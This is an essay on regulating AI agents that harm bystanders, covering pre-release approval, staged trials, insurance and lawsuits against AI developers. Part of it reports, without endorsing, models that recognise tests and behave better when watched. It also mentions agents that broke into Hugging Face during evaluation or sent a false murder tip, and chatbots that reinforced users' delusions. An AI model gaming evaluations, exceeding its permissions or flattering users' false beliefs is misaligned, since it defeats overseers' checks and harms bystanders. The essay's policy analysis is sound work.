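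Freezing the approved version wouldn't solve the problem, because training data go stale as the world changes, and a model can get worse without anyone touching it, as Kretschmer and colleagues point out. For example, an agent that nobody updates will keep sending complaints to an office that has closed. Developers should also be able to release a fix for a known danger at once and have the authority check it afterwards, though Waymo's problems with school buses show why that later check matters.

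Deployers may also give a model new tools after it is approved, which can make it more dangerous. Car regulators already have a way to approve products that several companies build in turn. TRL's *Approval Standards for AVs Non ADS Requirements*, a report by a British transport research company, includes this *multi-stage approval* among its options for automated vehicles. One company gets approval for an incomplete vehicle, such as a chassis, and another gets approval for the completed one. Similarly, a model developer could supply test results for the model, and the company that adds tools would have to test only what the tools make possible. That company would still have a lot to test, because the effects of adding a tool to a model are much harder to predict than those of putting a new body on a chassis.

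The hardest obstacle is that advanced models can often recognise a test. Developers and outside researchers have found this repeatedly, sometimes because a model's written reasoning mentions that the situation looks staged. Some models behave better when they detect a possible test, and in some experiments they misbehaved more often after researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with detecting tests. A model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's defeat device, which engineers wrote deliberately.

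Testers can make it harder for an agent to recognize a test by copying real tasks closely, including their spelling mistakes, but they can't rule it out, because a test of whether an agent will report a false emergency must not reach a real emergency line. An authority should therefore treat a pass as provisional and compare it with the agent's record in use. If an agent fails one task in 10,000 during tests and one in 500 after release, the authority has good reason to suspend approval even before anyone knows why.

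### The American government's early access

The United States comes closest to requiring approval for general-purpose models, although its system is officially voluntary. An executive order in June 2026 called for a framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, but the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created one anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

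The administration hasn't explained how it makes such decisions. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The best guide to the risks officials examine is the earlier work of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for dangers to national security and has concentrated on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

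Any of these could kill or injure huge numbers of bystanders, so it is reasonable to start with them. But a model could pass such a review and still make fake nude images of strangers from their photographs or send false tips to the police. Since the government already gets access for up to 30 days, it could add the 6,300 reporting tasks at little extra cost and run them in parallel in about a day. The lack of published criteria is harder to defend. Developers can't design a model to meet a standard they haven't seen, and bystanders can't tell whether anyone checked for the harm that worries them.

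### A trial before full release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models the choice between approval and liability. In the model, a developer chooses how novel to make its product, and the harm to outsiders is more uncertain for a more novel product. The developer can release the product to everyone at once or try it on a small group first. The trial reveals the harm exactly, and the developer then decides whether to release the product or withdraw it.

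Let *u* stand for the product's benefit, φ² for the harm to each household and *N* for the number of households, with benefit and harm scaled in the same way. The developer suffers the harm too, as one more member of society. Once the harm is known, releasing the product makes society better off only if

*u* ≥ (*N* + 1)φ²

The developer can charge users for the whole benefit but bears only its own share of the harm, so without regulation it releases the product whenever *u* ≥ φ².

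Suppose a product is worth $1 million in total to its users, but harms 999 households and the developer equally. Society gains only if the harm to each of these 1,000 parties is below $1,000. An unregulated developer would release the product even if the harm to each were $900,000.

Approval alone gives developers little reason to spend money on making a product safer than the rule requires. Suppose a regulator blocks every product that does more than $1,000 of harm to each party. A developer could design a product that does $900 of harm to each and leaves society $100,000 better off, or a safer one that does $100 of harm to each and leaves society $900,000 better off. The developer itself would gain almost the same amount from either, $999,100 from the first and $999,900 from the second.

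Liability alone works if the developer can pay in full, because it then bears all the harm and wants the same design, trial and release as society does. But suppose its payments can't exceed its revenue of $1 million, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the product does $10 million of harm to each party, including the developer. The total expected harm is $10 million, so a trial is clearly worthwhile. The developer expects to pay only $1,000 in damages and to suffer $10,000 of harm itself, so it will release the product to everyone straight away.

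The third policy combines a compulsory trial with liability, and it comes close to the best outcome even when the developer can't pay damages in full. After the trial, the developer knows how harmful the product is and no longer has to decide whether to risk a small chance of disaster. If the harm turns out to be more than $1,000 each, damages will take almost all of its revenue or more, so it withdraws the product without being ordered to. The policy falls slightly short of the best outcome because safe products must also go through the trial, but this matters little if the trial is short compared with the product's life.

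This is a good argument for trials, but they are harder in practice than in the model. A small real trial will usually miss a harm that happens once in a million runs. Developers' own trials also tend to measure whether users are happy, so a regulator would have to require someone to contact the people who received the agent's messages. Those people didn't volunteer for the trial, which is a reason to keep it small at first and to compensate anyone it harms.

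The same economists have since changed their conclusion. The version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* dated May 2026 (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that developers are more optimistic about risk than society is and that regulators can't observe how optimistic. Liability then fails even if the developer can pay, because a developer that doesn't expect to cause harm doesn't expect to pay damages. The best policy in this version is for the regulator to decide whether a product needs a trial, then approve or withdraw it based on the results.

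The two versions conflict less than they seem to. The newer model treats the product's design as fixed, so it omits the design choice that made approval fall short in the older one. It also evaluates every outcome using the regulator's beliefs, which favours the regulator. If developers choose risky designs and also underestimate the risks, the two papers suggest combining trials, approval and liability. The newer paper notes that Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks first, so at least one developer has found such a trial practical.

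A regulator could make trials safer by raising the limit on use in steps. Suppose an agent may run 10,000 times a day for the first 30 days. If nobody finds any harm in those 300,000 runs, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000. At 100,000 runs a day, that would mean at most one harm a day on average. A second month without harm would justify a million runs a day with the same upper limit on daily harm, and a third would justify ten million. This works only if the rule's usual assumptions hold and people use the agent in much the same way at each step. Ninety days is a long time for a product that changes every month, so regulators should require these steps only for agents whose mistakes can seriously hurt people.

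### The case against approval

Delaying a release can harm bystanders as well as users. Suppose the current version of an agent harms 100 strangers a day and a new version would harm 50. A 30-day review then results in 1,500 avoidable harms. But suppose also that one new version in twenty is bad and would harm 1,000 people a day until somebody noticed. If noticing takes 60 days, a review that always catches bad versions prevents an average of 2,700 additional harms per version, while delaying the good ones results in 1,425. If noticing takes only 20 days, the review prevents 900, which is fewer than the delay causes. The figures are invented, but they show why a regulator that gets better at spotting harm after release has less need for approval beforehand.

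Approval also favours large companies, which can spread the cost over many customers. The FDA charges more than $500,000 to review an application for a high-risk medical device, though small businesses pay less. A fee like that would be trivial for OpenAI but could bankrupt a five-person company. Exempting products with little use would help, much as Europe's small-series scheme does for vehicles. The exemption should depend on how often the agent runs rather than on the size of the company, because a five-person company can do a lot of damage with an agent that runs ten million times a day.

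Large companies may also influence the regulator meant to control them, a problem economists call *regulatory capture*. They employ the experts, can offer officials better-paid jobs, and benefit from tests that their rivals can't afford. Publishing the test results and letting outside researchers challenge them would make capture easier to spot. Self-certification doesn't solve the problem, because it lets the company judge its own product.

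Bronwyn Howell, an economist, makes a different objection in *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Early laws required a man with a red flag to walk in front of each motor car. Howell argues that regulators were treating the car like a runaway horse, because they understood that danger, and so gave up the car's main benefit, speed. The flag also gave the public a false sense of security and kept it from learning to live with fast traffic. AI regulators may likewise test for the risks they know and miss the real ones.

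The warning about unknown risks is sound, and the Cruise collision supports it. The red flag is a weaker argument against approval, because it was required for every car, however well the car could stop. A performance test would have let makers with good brakes do without it. Lifting the restriction also didn't make pedestrians safe. Britain stopped requiring someone to walk ahead of cars in 1896, but compulsory European tests of how badly a car injures a pedestrian began only in 2005, and pedestrians had to do most of the adapting in between.

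Sharkey proposes learning about unknown risks from lawsuits. A victim's lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees, so a case may reveal a danger the regulator never considered. But approval can block this source of information. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of a device protects its maker from most claims under state law. This protection doesn't cover devices that reach the market through a lighter procedure for products substantially equivalent to existing ones.

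Sharkey proposes that courts ask whether a claim rests on risks that the FDA weighed when it approved the product. If the claim rests on new information, the case should go ahead. This would work well for AI products too. A developer would be protected from lawsuits only over dangers that it had disclosed and the regulator had examined, so it would gain nothing by hiding others.

Lawsuits won't reveal harms that are too small to sue over. Regulators would learn about these sooner if companies had to pass on every bystander complaint about their AI agents.

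## When must an AI company pay an injured bystander?

A lawsuit can expose a danger that regulators missed, but only if the victim has a claim that a court will hear. An AI company will probably have to pay when a defect in its product physically injures a bystander. Its liability is much less clear when a user of the product commits an act of violence, and bystanders who lose only money or time will often get nothing.

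### How strangers gained the right to sue

People hurt by a product could once sue only the business that sold it to them. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue the manufacturer for carelessness after a wheel collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. In 1963, California's Supreme Court made manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products.

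Bystanders got the same right in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). Sandra Elmore's Rambler had crossed into the path of an oncoming car, and there was evidence that its drive shaft had come loose. The people in the other car had not bought or used the Rambler. The California court held that they could sue the Rambler's maker, and that bystanders deserve more protection than buyers if anything, because only buyers can inspect a car and choose a reputable brand. Most American states later accepted bystanders' claims too.

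### What the victim has to prove

A claimant generally has to show that the thing was a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

American courts disagree about whether software is a product. The mother of a murdered man sued the organisation that had developed a risk-scoring algorithm, which a New Jersey court had consulted before releasing the alleged killer from jail. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected her claim, holding that the algorithm wasn't a product, partly because it was neither tangible nor sold commercially.

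In May 2025, a federal court in Florida was more receptive to a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used the Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that strict liability covers tangible goods, not software, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The judge let the claim proceed, but only where it concerned the app's design and not the ideas expressed in its conversations. A bystander in a similar case would therefore do better to challenge a design choice, such as training a chatbot to agree with its user, than a particular sentence the chatbot produced.

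Users of an AI model usually all get the same model, so most claims will be about its design or a missing warning. In California, once the victim shows that a design caused the injury, the maker can win by proving that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the victim to identify a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used, which is hard for someone who has never seen how the product works internally.

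A bystander's family has won a large case over driver-assistance software. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for his phone. It killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside a parked car, and injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver and one-third to Tesla, and valued the losses of her family and boyfriend at $129 million. The driver's carelessness didn't excuse Tesla, but it reduced the compensation Tesla owed to about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

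### Europe's new directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, removes much of the doubt about software by covering it, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's device or the developer's servers. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and holds their makers strictly liable for defects. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take into account the product's ability to keep learning after release.

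Any human being who suffers covered damage can claim, including a bystander. A company can't claim for its own losses, and the kinds of damage are limited:

| What happens to the bystander | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A delivery robot breaks someone's leg | Yes |
| An agent deletes a stranger's family photographs | Yes, if they were not for professional use |
| An agent deletes another company's file | No |
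| A crawler crashes a shop's website | No |
| A chatbot's false accusation costs someone a job | No, unless it causes a medically recognised psychological injury |
| A user makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate | Only for a medically recognised psychological injury, and if the tool was defective |
| Smart glasses identify a passer-by | No, since a loss of privacy isn't enough |

The directive also makes it easier to prove a case. Suppose an AI agent deletes a stranger's photographs. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A court can also presume that the product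 was defective, that the defect caused the harm, or both, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that what the court would presume is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

A maker can't use its terms of service to limit what it owes an injured person, and it doesn't owe less because a third party's act contributed to the damage. But it can generally avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a business that builds such software into a product it sells is responsible for the resulting product.

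Each EU country must write these rules into its own law by 9 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, but a victim generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so most claims in the next year or two may also fall under those rules.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring claims based on carelessness, including some that product liability doesn't cover. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The shop with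 the crashed website must therefore rely on national law, which varies from country to country.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Most American suits by bystanders over chatbots involve a user who hurt somebody. The facts below are mainly allegations, and the rulings reported so far in these cases have been about procedure.

According to Suzanne Adams's estate, ChatGPT told her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, that she was watching him, and agreed that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. The estate blames GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to a week and instructed the model not to challenge false premises. Collins and colleagues report that the estate is also suing Microsoft, alleging that it approved the release despite knowing the tests had been shortened. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking but did not address the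 merits of the claims.

Soelberg killed himself after killing his mother, and his estate has filed a separate suit in federal court. OpenAI asked that court to pause or dismiss the suit because the two cases overlapped. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 in *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, the Daily Journal (2026) reports. He did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible for either death.

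Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as reasoning that a design that encourages violence against others isn't necessarily the same as one that encourages self-harm. A company may also know about one risk and not the other. If other judges agree, the Adams estate will need evidence that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that a deluded user might attack someone else. Showing that the company knew some users were suicidal would not be enough.

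The Adams lawsuit has joined about a dozen others in the California state courts, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Many of those lawsuits concern harm to users. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who say that ChatGPT drove their relatives to self-harm or suicide. A shared proceeding can spread the cost of experts and evidence, but a settlement designed for users might not meet the needs of a family whose relative never used the product.

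### A stalking victim who asked for help

In the stalking case, the victim, who is suing as Jane Doe, says she told OpenAI about the danger herself. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that in August 2025 an automated system flagged her ex-boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and shut it down. According to the complaint, an employee reviewed the account the next day and decided that closing it had been a mistake, although one of the conversations was titled "Violence list expansion", and OpenAI restored his access.

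In November Doe reported him to OpenAI as her stalker. She says the company called her report extremely serious and promised to act, but did nothing. Meanwhile he was using ChatGPT to write fake psychological assessments of her. One gave her an integrity score of 26% and him 96%. In January 2026 police arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies, including bomb threats. Doe doesn't have his chat logs, so she is relying on documents he sent her, emails and his own descriptions of the conversations.

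Doe's first claim is *negligent entrustment*, which means giving something to a person who you know, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. Even the law that shields American gun makers allows such claims against sellers. Although a court may object that ChatGPT is a service and not an object like a car, OpenAI had more control than someone who lends a car, because it could have closed the account at any time. If Doe can prove the flag and her own report, she has unusually strong evidence of what the company knew.

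### The Tumbler Ridge and Florida State shootings

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them children at a secondary school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but hadn't told the police, and the shooter had opened another account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

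By September there were 37 claims against OpenAI, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier blamed the latest ones on the company's withdrawal from mediation. The province then filed its own suit, which alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

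OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the cases raise questions about local policing, mental-health care and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). These are reasonable points, but the choice of court could also affect how much OpenAI pays. Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at roughly C$450,000 to C$500,000 in today's money, and British Columbia's wrongful-death law doesn't compensate families for grief. A California court might still apply some of that law.

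On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations. She allowed only narrow redactions, including of advice on making weapons, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The order doesn't decide whether the suits can proceed, but it lets outsiders examine evidence that OpenAI wanted to keep sealed.

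The Florida cases concern a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people and wounded several others. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused, a student, on where and when a shooting would have the most victims. He has pleaded not guilty. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the two people killed, is suing both the accused and OpenAI. Her suit cites records of more than 16,000 interactions with the chatbot over about 18 months, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit*. A survivor filed a separate suit against OpenAI in August 2026.

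OpenAI denies wrongdoing and has asked a federal court to dismiss one of the Florida suits. It argues that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

| Case | What OpenAI allegedly knew beforehand | Could it have identified the victim? |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | That GPT-4o was too agreeable and insufficiently tested | Her son discussed her, but the public chats contain no plan to kill her |
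| Doe | Its own safety flag and her report | Yes, she gave her name |
| Tumbler Ridge | Its staff had flagged the account and recommended telling the police | Not known |
| Florida State | Only what was in the conversations, which OpenAI says didn't reveal the plan | A campus, but no named person |

### Did the company owe the victim anything?

American law generally doesn't require people to protect a stranger from somebody else, so a passer-by who overhears a threat can usually walk on. The main exception for people who hear threats at work comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the student. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her about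 two months later.

In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim or telling the police. Four years later the same court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. It reasoned that warning every parent nearby would have done little good.

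On this approach Doe has the best case, because OpenAI knew who she was. The Tumbler Ridge families have a harder case if the shooter named no target, though a call to the police could have helped even without names. Florida's courts may be even less receptive to such claims, because in 1991 an appeals court there refused to follow *Tarasoff*.

A chatbot company also differs from a therapist. A therapist is trained to judge patients and sees a few dozen of them in person, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write fiction or joke about violence. But users may tell a chatbot things they would hide from a therapist, and OpenAI already searches conversations for signs of danger. In Doe's case and the Tumbler Ridge cases, the plaintiffs say that employees reviewed the account and made a decision about it, so the number of users is a weaker excuse.

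Victims may not need to rely on *Tarasoff*. A company that makes a danger worse isn't protected by the rule that nobody has to rescue a stranger, because that rule covers only people who fail to act. If ChatGPT gave a gunman tactical advice or persuaded a sick man that his mother was poisoning him, the claim concerns what OpenAI's own product did. A judge could reasonably find that OpenAI had no duty to call the police but did have a duty to design a chatbot that doesn't help plan a massacre. PBS reports that the Florida widow's suit combines the two duties by arguing that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when a conversation revealed a specific plan for imminent harm.

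### The user's crime

Even if the company was careless, it can argue that the killer's choice broke the chain of causation between its carelessness and the death. Courts often accept this argument when the crime was hard to foresee. They are less likely to accept it when the risk of such a crime is what made the company's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock can't easily avoid liability by blaming the burglar, because locks are meant to keep burglars out.

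The same reasoning helps a claimant who can show that OpenAI's safety team had flagged a user for violence, but it helps the Adams estate less unless violence by deluded users was foreseeable in general. Every claimant must also show that the attack wouldn't have happened without the chatbot's contribution, and the chat logs may not be enough to prove this.

A family that proves all this may still not collect everything. In California, each careless defendant is liable for all of a victim's financial losses but only for its own share of losses such as pain or lost companionship. Suppose a killing costs a family $2 million in lost income and $8 million in lost companionship, and a jury assigns 20% of the blame to the developer. The developer owes $2 million plus 20% of $8 million, or $3.6 million. If the killer has no money, the family can't collect the remaining $6.4 million. Under residual-manufacturer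 liability, the developer would pay that too. The EU directive would also make a liable developer pay for all the losses that national law recognises.

### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, protects online services from liability as publishers of information that somebody else provides, so a victim usually can't sue a social network over a user's post. ChatGPT composes its own replies, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that somebody else provided them. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said they don't think it covers generative AI. A company could still argue that its model only rearranges what users and websites supply.

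The First Amendment's protection of free speech may be a better defence. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. The court held that a book's ideas aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. OpenAI could argue that answers about guns or crowded places are information of the same kind.

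There is also precedent for holding a publisher responsible when a reader kills strangers. In 1993 a hired killer followed a manual called *Hit Man* in murdering a mother, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that the First Amendment didn't bar the families' suit, and the publisher later settled. But for the purposes of the First Amendment argument, the publisher had conceded that it intended to help criminals, a concession OpenAI would not make.

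At an early stage of the Character.AI case, the judge declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. In the Florida State litigation, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Chabba's widow has asked the court to reject the free-speech defence. A sensible rule would protect general information that anyone could find in a library, but not advice that a system adapts to one person's plan to kill. Some cases would still fall in between, such as when a chatbot answers fifty innocent-looking questions that add up to a plan.

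### The cost of reporting users

A duty to report dangerous users would affect far more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users, 80 of whom will attack someone this year. A very good detection system might catch 90% of the attackers and wrongly flag only one in 10,000 innocent users. It would then flag 72 attackers and about 80,000 innocent users, more than 1,100 for each attacker. Even if human reviewers cleared 99% of those innocent users and missed none of the attackers, the police would receive about 800 mistaken reports.

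Each report could bring armed officers to the home of a novelist or a frightened teenager. People with violent thoughts they will never act on might also stop talking about them, and some could become more dangerous as a result. Some of these harms fall on people who never agreed to them, such as relatives whose troubles a user describes.

The Tumbler Ridge families can reply that OpenAI had already read enough to ban the shooter, so telling the police would have required little additional surveillance. The company can also take milder steps, such as keeping banned users from opening new accounts, refusing to discuss weapons with them, or asking a trained reviewer to decide whether a threat is specific and imminent. Answering a stalking victim who has reported her stalker barely affects anyone's privacy.

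Courts will have to be careful about what they count as a company's knowledge of a danger. If a company is liable only for dangers its employees have noticed, it can reduce its legal risk by reviewing fewer conversations. But if it is liable for whatever a reasonable company would have noticed, it has a reason to watch everyone more closely. A limited duty might work best. The company would have to act on the warnings it receives and keep a reasonable system for receiving them, but it wouldn't have to read every conversation.

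### When the agent itself makes the mistake

Many of these difficulties disappear if nobody meant any harm. Suppose a factory's AI agent orders the wrong chemical and the fumes injure people next door. No criminal comes between the product and the victims, and ordering chemicals isn't an expression of ideas. The neighbours could sue the factory for giving the agent too much authority and the developer for supplying a defective product. The dispute would mostly be about how to divide the damages between the factory and the developer.

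A business can't avoid its share of liability by blaming the software. When Air Canada suggested in 2024 that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, a Canadian tribunal rejected the idea and made the airline compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed. California bans defendants from blaming an autonomous AI system, which should lead to the same result.

Product liability may not cover a company's own experiments. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was under evaluation, and the one that sent the false murder tip was doing an internal exercise. Neither company had supplied its agent to a customer for that work, so a victim would probably have to prove that the company was careless. A victim should be able to do that when the company left an internet connection open by mistake or let an agent submit forms on live websites.

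The main obstacle for victims of an AI agent's mistakes is often that their losses are purely financial. American courts usually don't let strangers recover such losses when they result from carelessness. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove away thousands of residents, because the leak hadn't damaged the businesses' property. A shop that loses a day's sales because of somebody else's agent could lose its case for the same reason.

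The shop might do better with an old claim for interfering with another person's property. In 2000 a federal court in California relied on it to stop a company from crawling eBay's auction site about 100,000 times a day. Three years later the state's Supreme Court limited such claims to cases where the intruder damages a computer or impairs how it works, so sending unwanted emails to a company's employees wasn't enough. An agent that crashes a server would meet that test, but one that wastes a volunteer's time with a worthless bug report probably wouldn't.

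### Victims who win and still can't collect

A court judgment is worth little if the defendant can't pay it, and the usual solution is insurance. But insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company that doesn't pay for its mistakes has less reason to prevent them (*moral hazard*). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers prevent enough accidents to outweigh this effect. Insurers can charge risky customers more, require safeguards, carry out inspections, make customers pay part of each loss, and fund safety research.

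Suppose an uninsured developer causes $10 million of harm a year. With insurance, it takes less care, which would raise the harm to $12 million, but its insurer requires safeguards that prevent $5 million of that, leaving $7 million. Victims are also more likely to collect compensation. If the safeguards prevented only $1 million, the harm would be $11 million, and insurance would have made bystanders less safe.

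Insurers have sometimes failed to discipline their customers. Trout cites critics who found that some insurers charged too little to win customers, encouraged box-ticking or helped clients hide information. Insurers can also discipline customers by refusing to pay after gross negligence, but this hurts the victim too. An AI insurance law could avoid this by making insurers pay the victim first, as European motor insurers generally must.

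Trout expects insurance to reduce harm most for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers, since customers don't press companies to prevent them. But the leading developers are unlikely to arrange suitable cover voluntarily, so Trout favours requiring a few of them to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. The members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so they have a reason to check each other's safety. The law would also bar a developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owns, because such an insurer spreads no risk and is unlikely to be strict.

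Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from more AI insurance but didn't fund the research. The proposal is also fairly restrained for someone in that business, since it rejects a broad insurance requirement for routine risks. It therefore leaves out most of the bystanders an AI agent is likely to harm, who may lose a few thousand dollars in incidents that aren't catastrophes.

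Some insurers are limiting their cover for these risks. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business policies. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked regulators for permission to limit their AI cover. A small company with such an exclusion could be insured if a visitor slips on its floor but not if its AI agent destroys a stranger's records. Large developers may also have too little cover. The same newspaper reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, only slightly more than the jury ordered Tesla to pay over one crash.

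A no-fault fund would pay victims without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a 75-cent tax on each dose for every disease it prevents. It has paid out more than $5 billion. New Zealand compensates almost all accidental injuries this way, and in return injured people generally can't sue for compensation.

A fund to compensate bystanders harmed by AI agents could be cheap to finance. If an agent runs ten million times a day, a levy of a tenth of a cent per run would raise $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That would cover 3,650 claims of $1,000, before administrative costs. The fund would still need evidence that an agent had caused the loss, or people would claim for files they had deleted themselves. The rate should depend on each agent's safety record, since a flat levy wouldn't encourage safer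 designs.

Neither insurance nor a fund could fully cover the largest disasters, where the judgment-proof problem is also worst. Suppose a developer could pay at most $100 billion, and its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected bill is only $10 million. A precaution that costs $50 million a year and halves the chance would cut the expected harm by $500 million a year but the developer's expected bill by only $5 million, so a regulator would have to require it.

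The same developer has a much stronger incentive to prevent ordinary accidents. If its model causes 1,000 injuries a year at $100,000 each, and victims can collect damages, the developer will spend $20 million to prevent half of them because doing so saves $50 million.

To make liability work better for disasters, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a company causes a smaller accident that could easily have become a catastrophe. The added damages would reflect the larger risk the company took, so it would pay for some of that risk while it could still afford to. But this works only if a smaller accident happens first, and a jury would have to estimate how close the company had come to causing a catastrophe.
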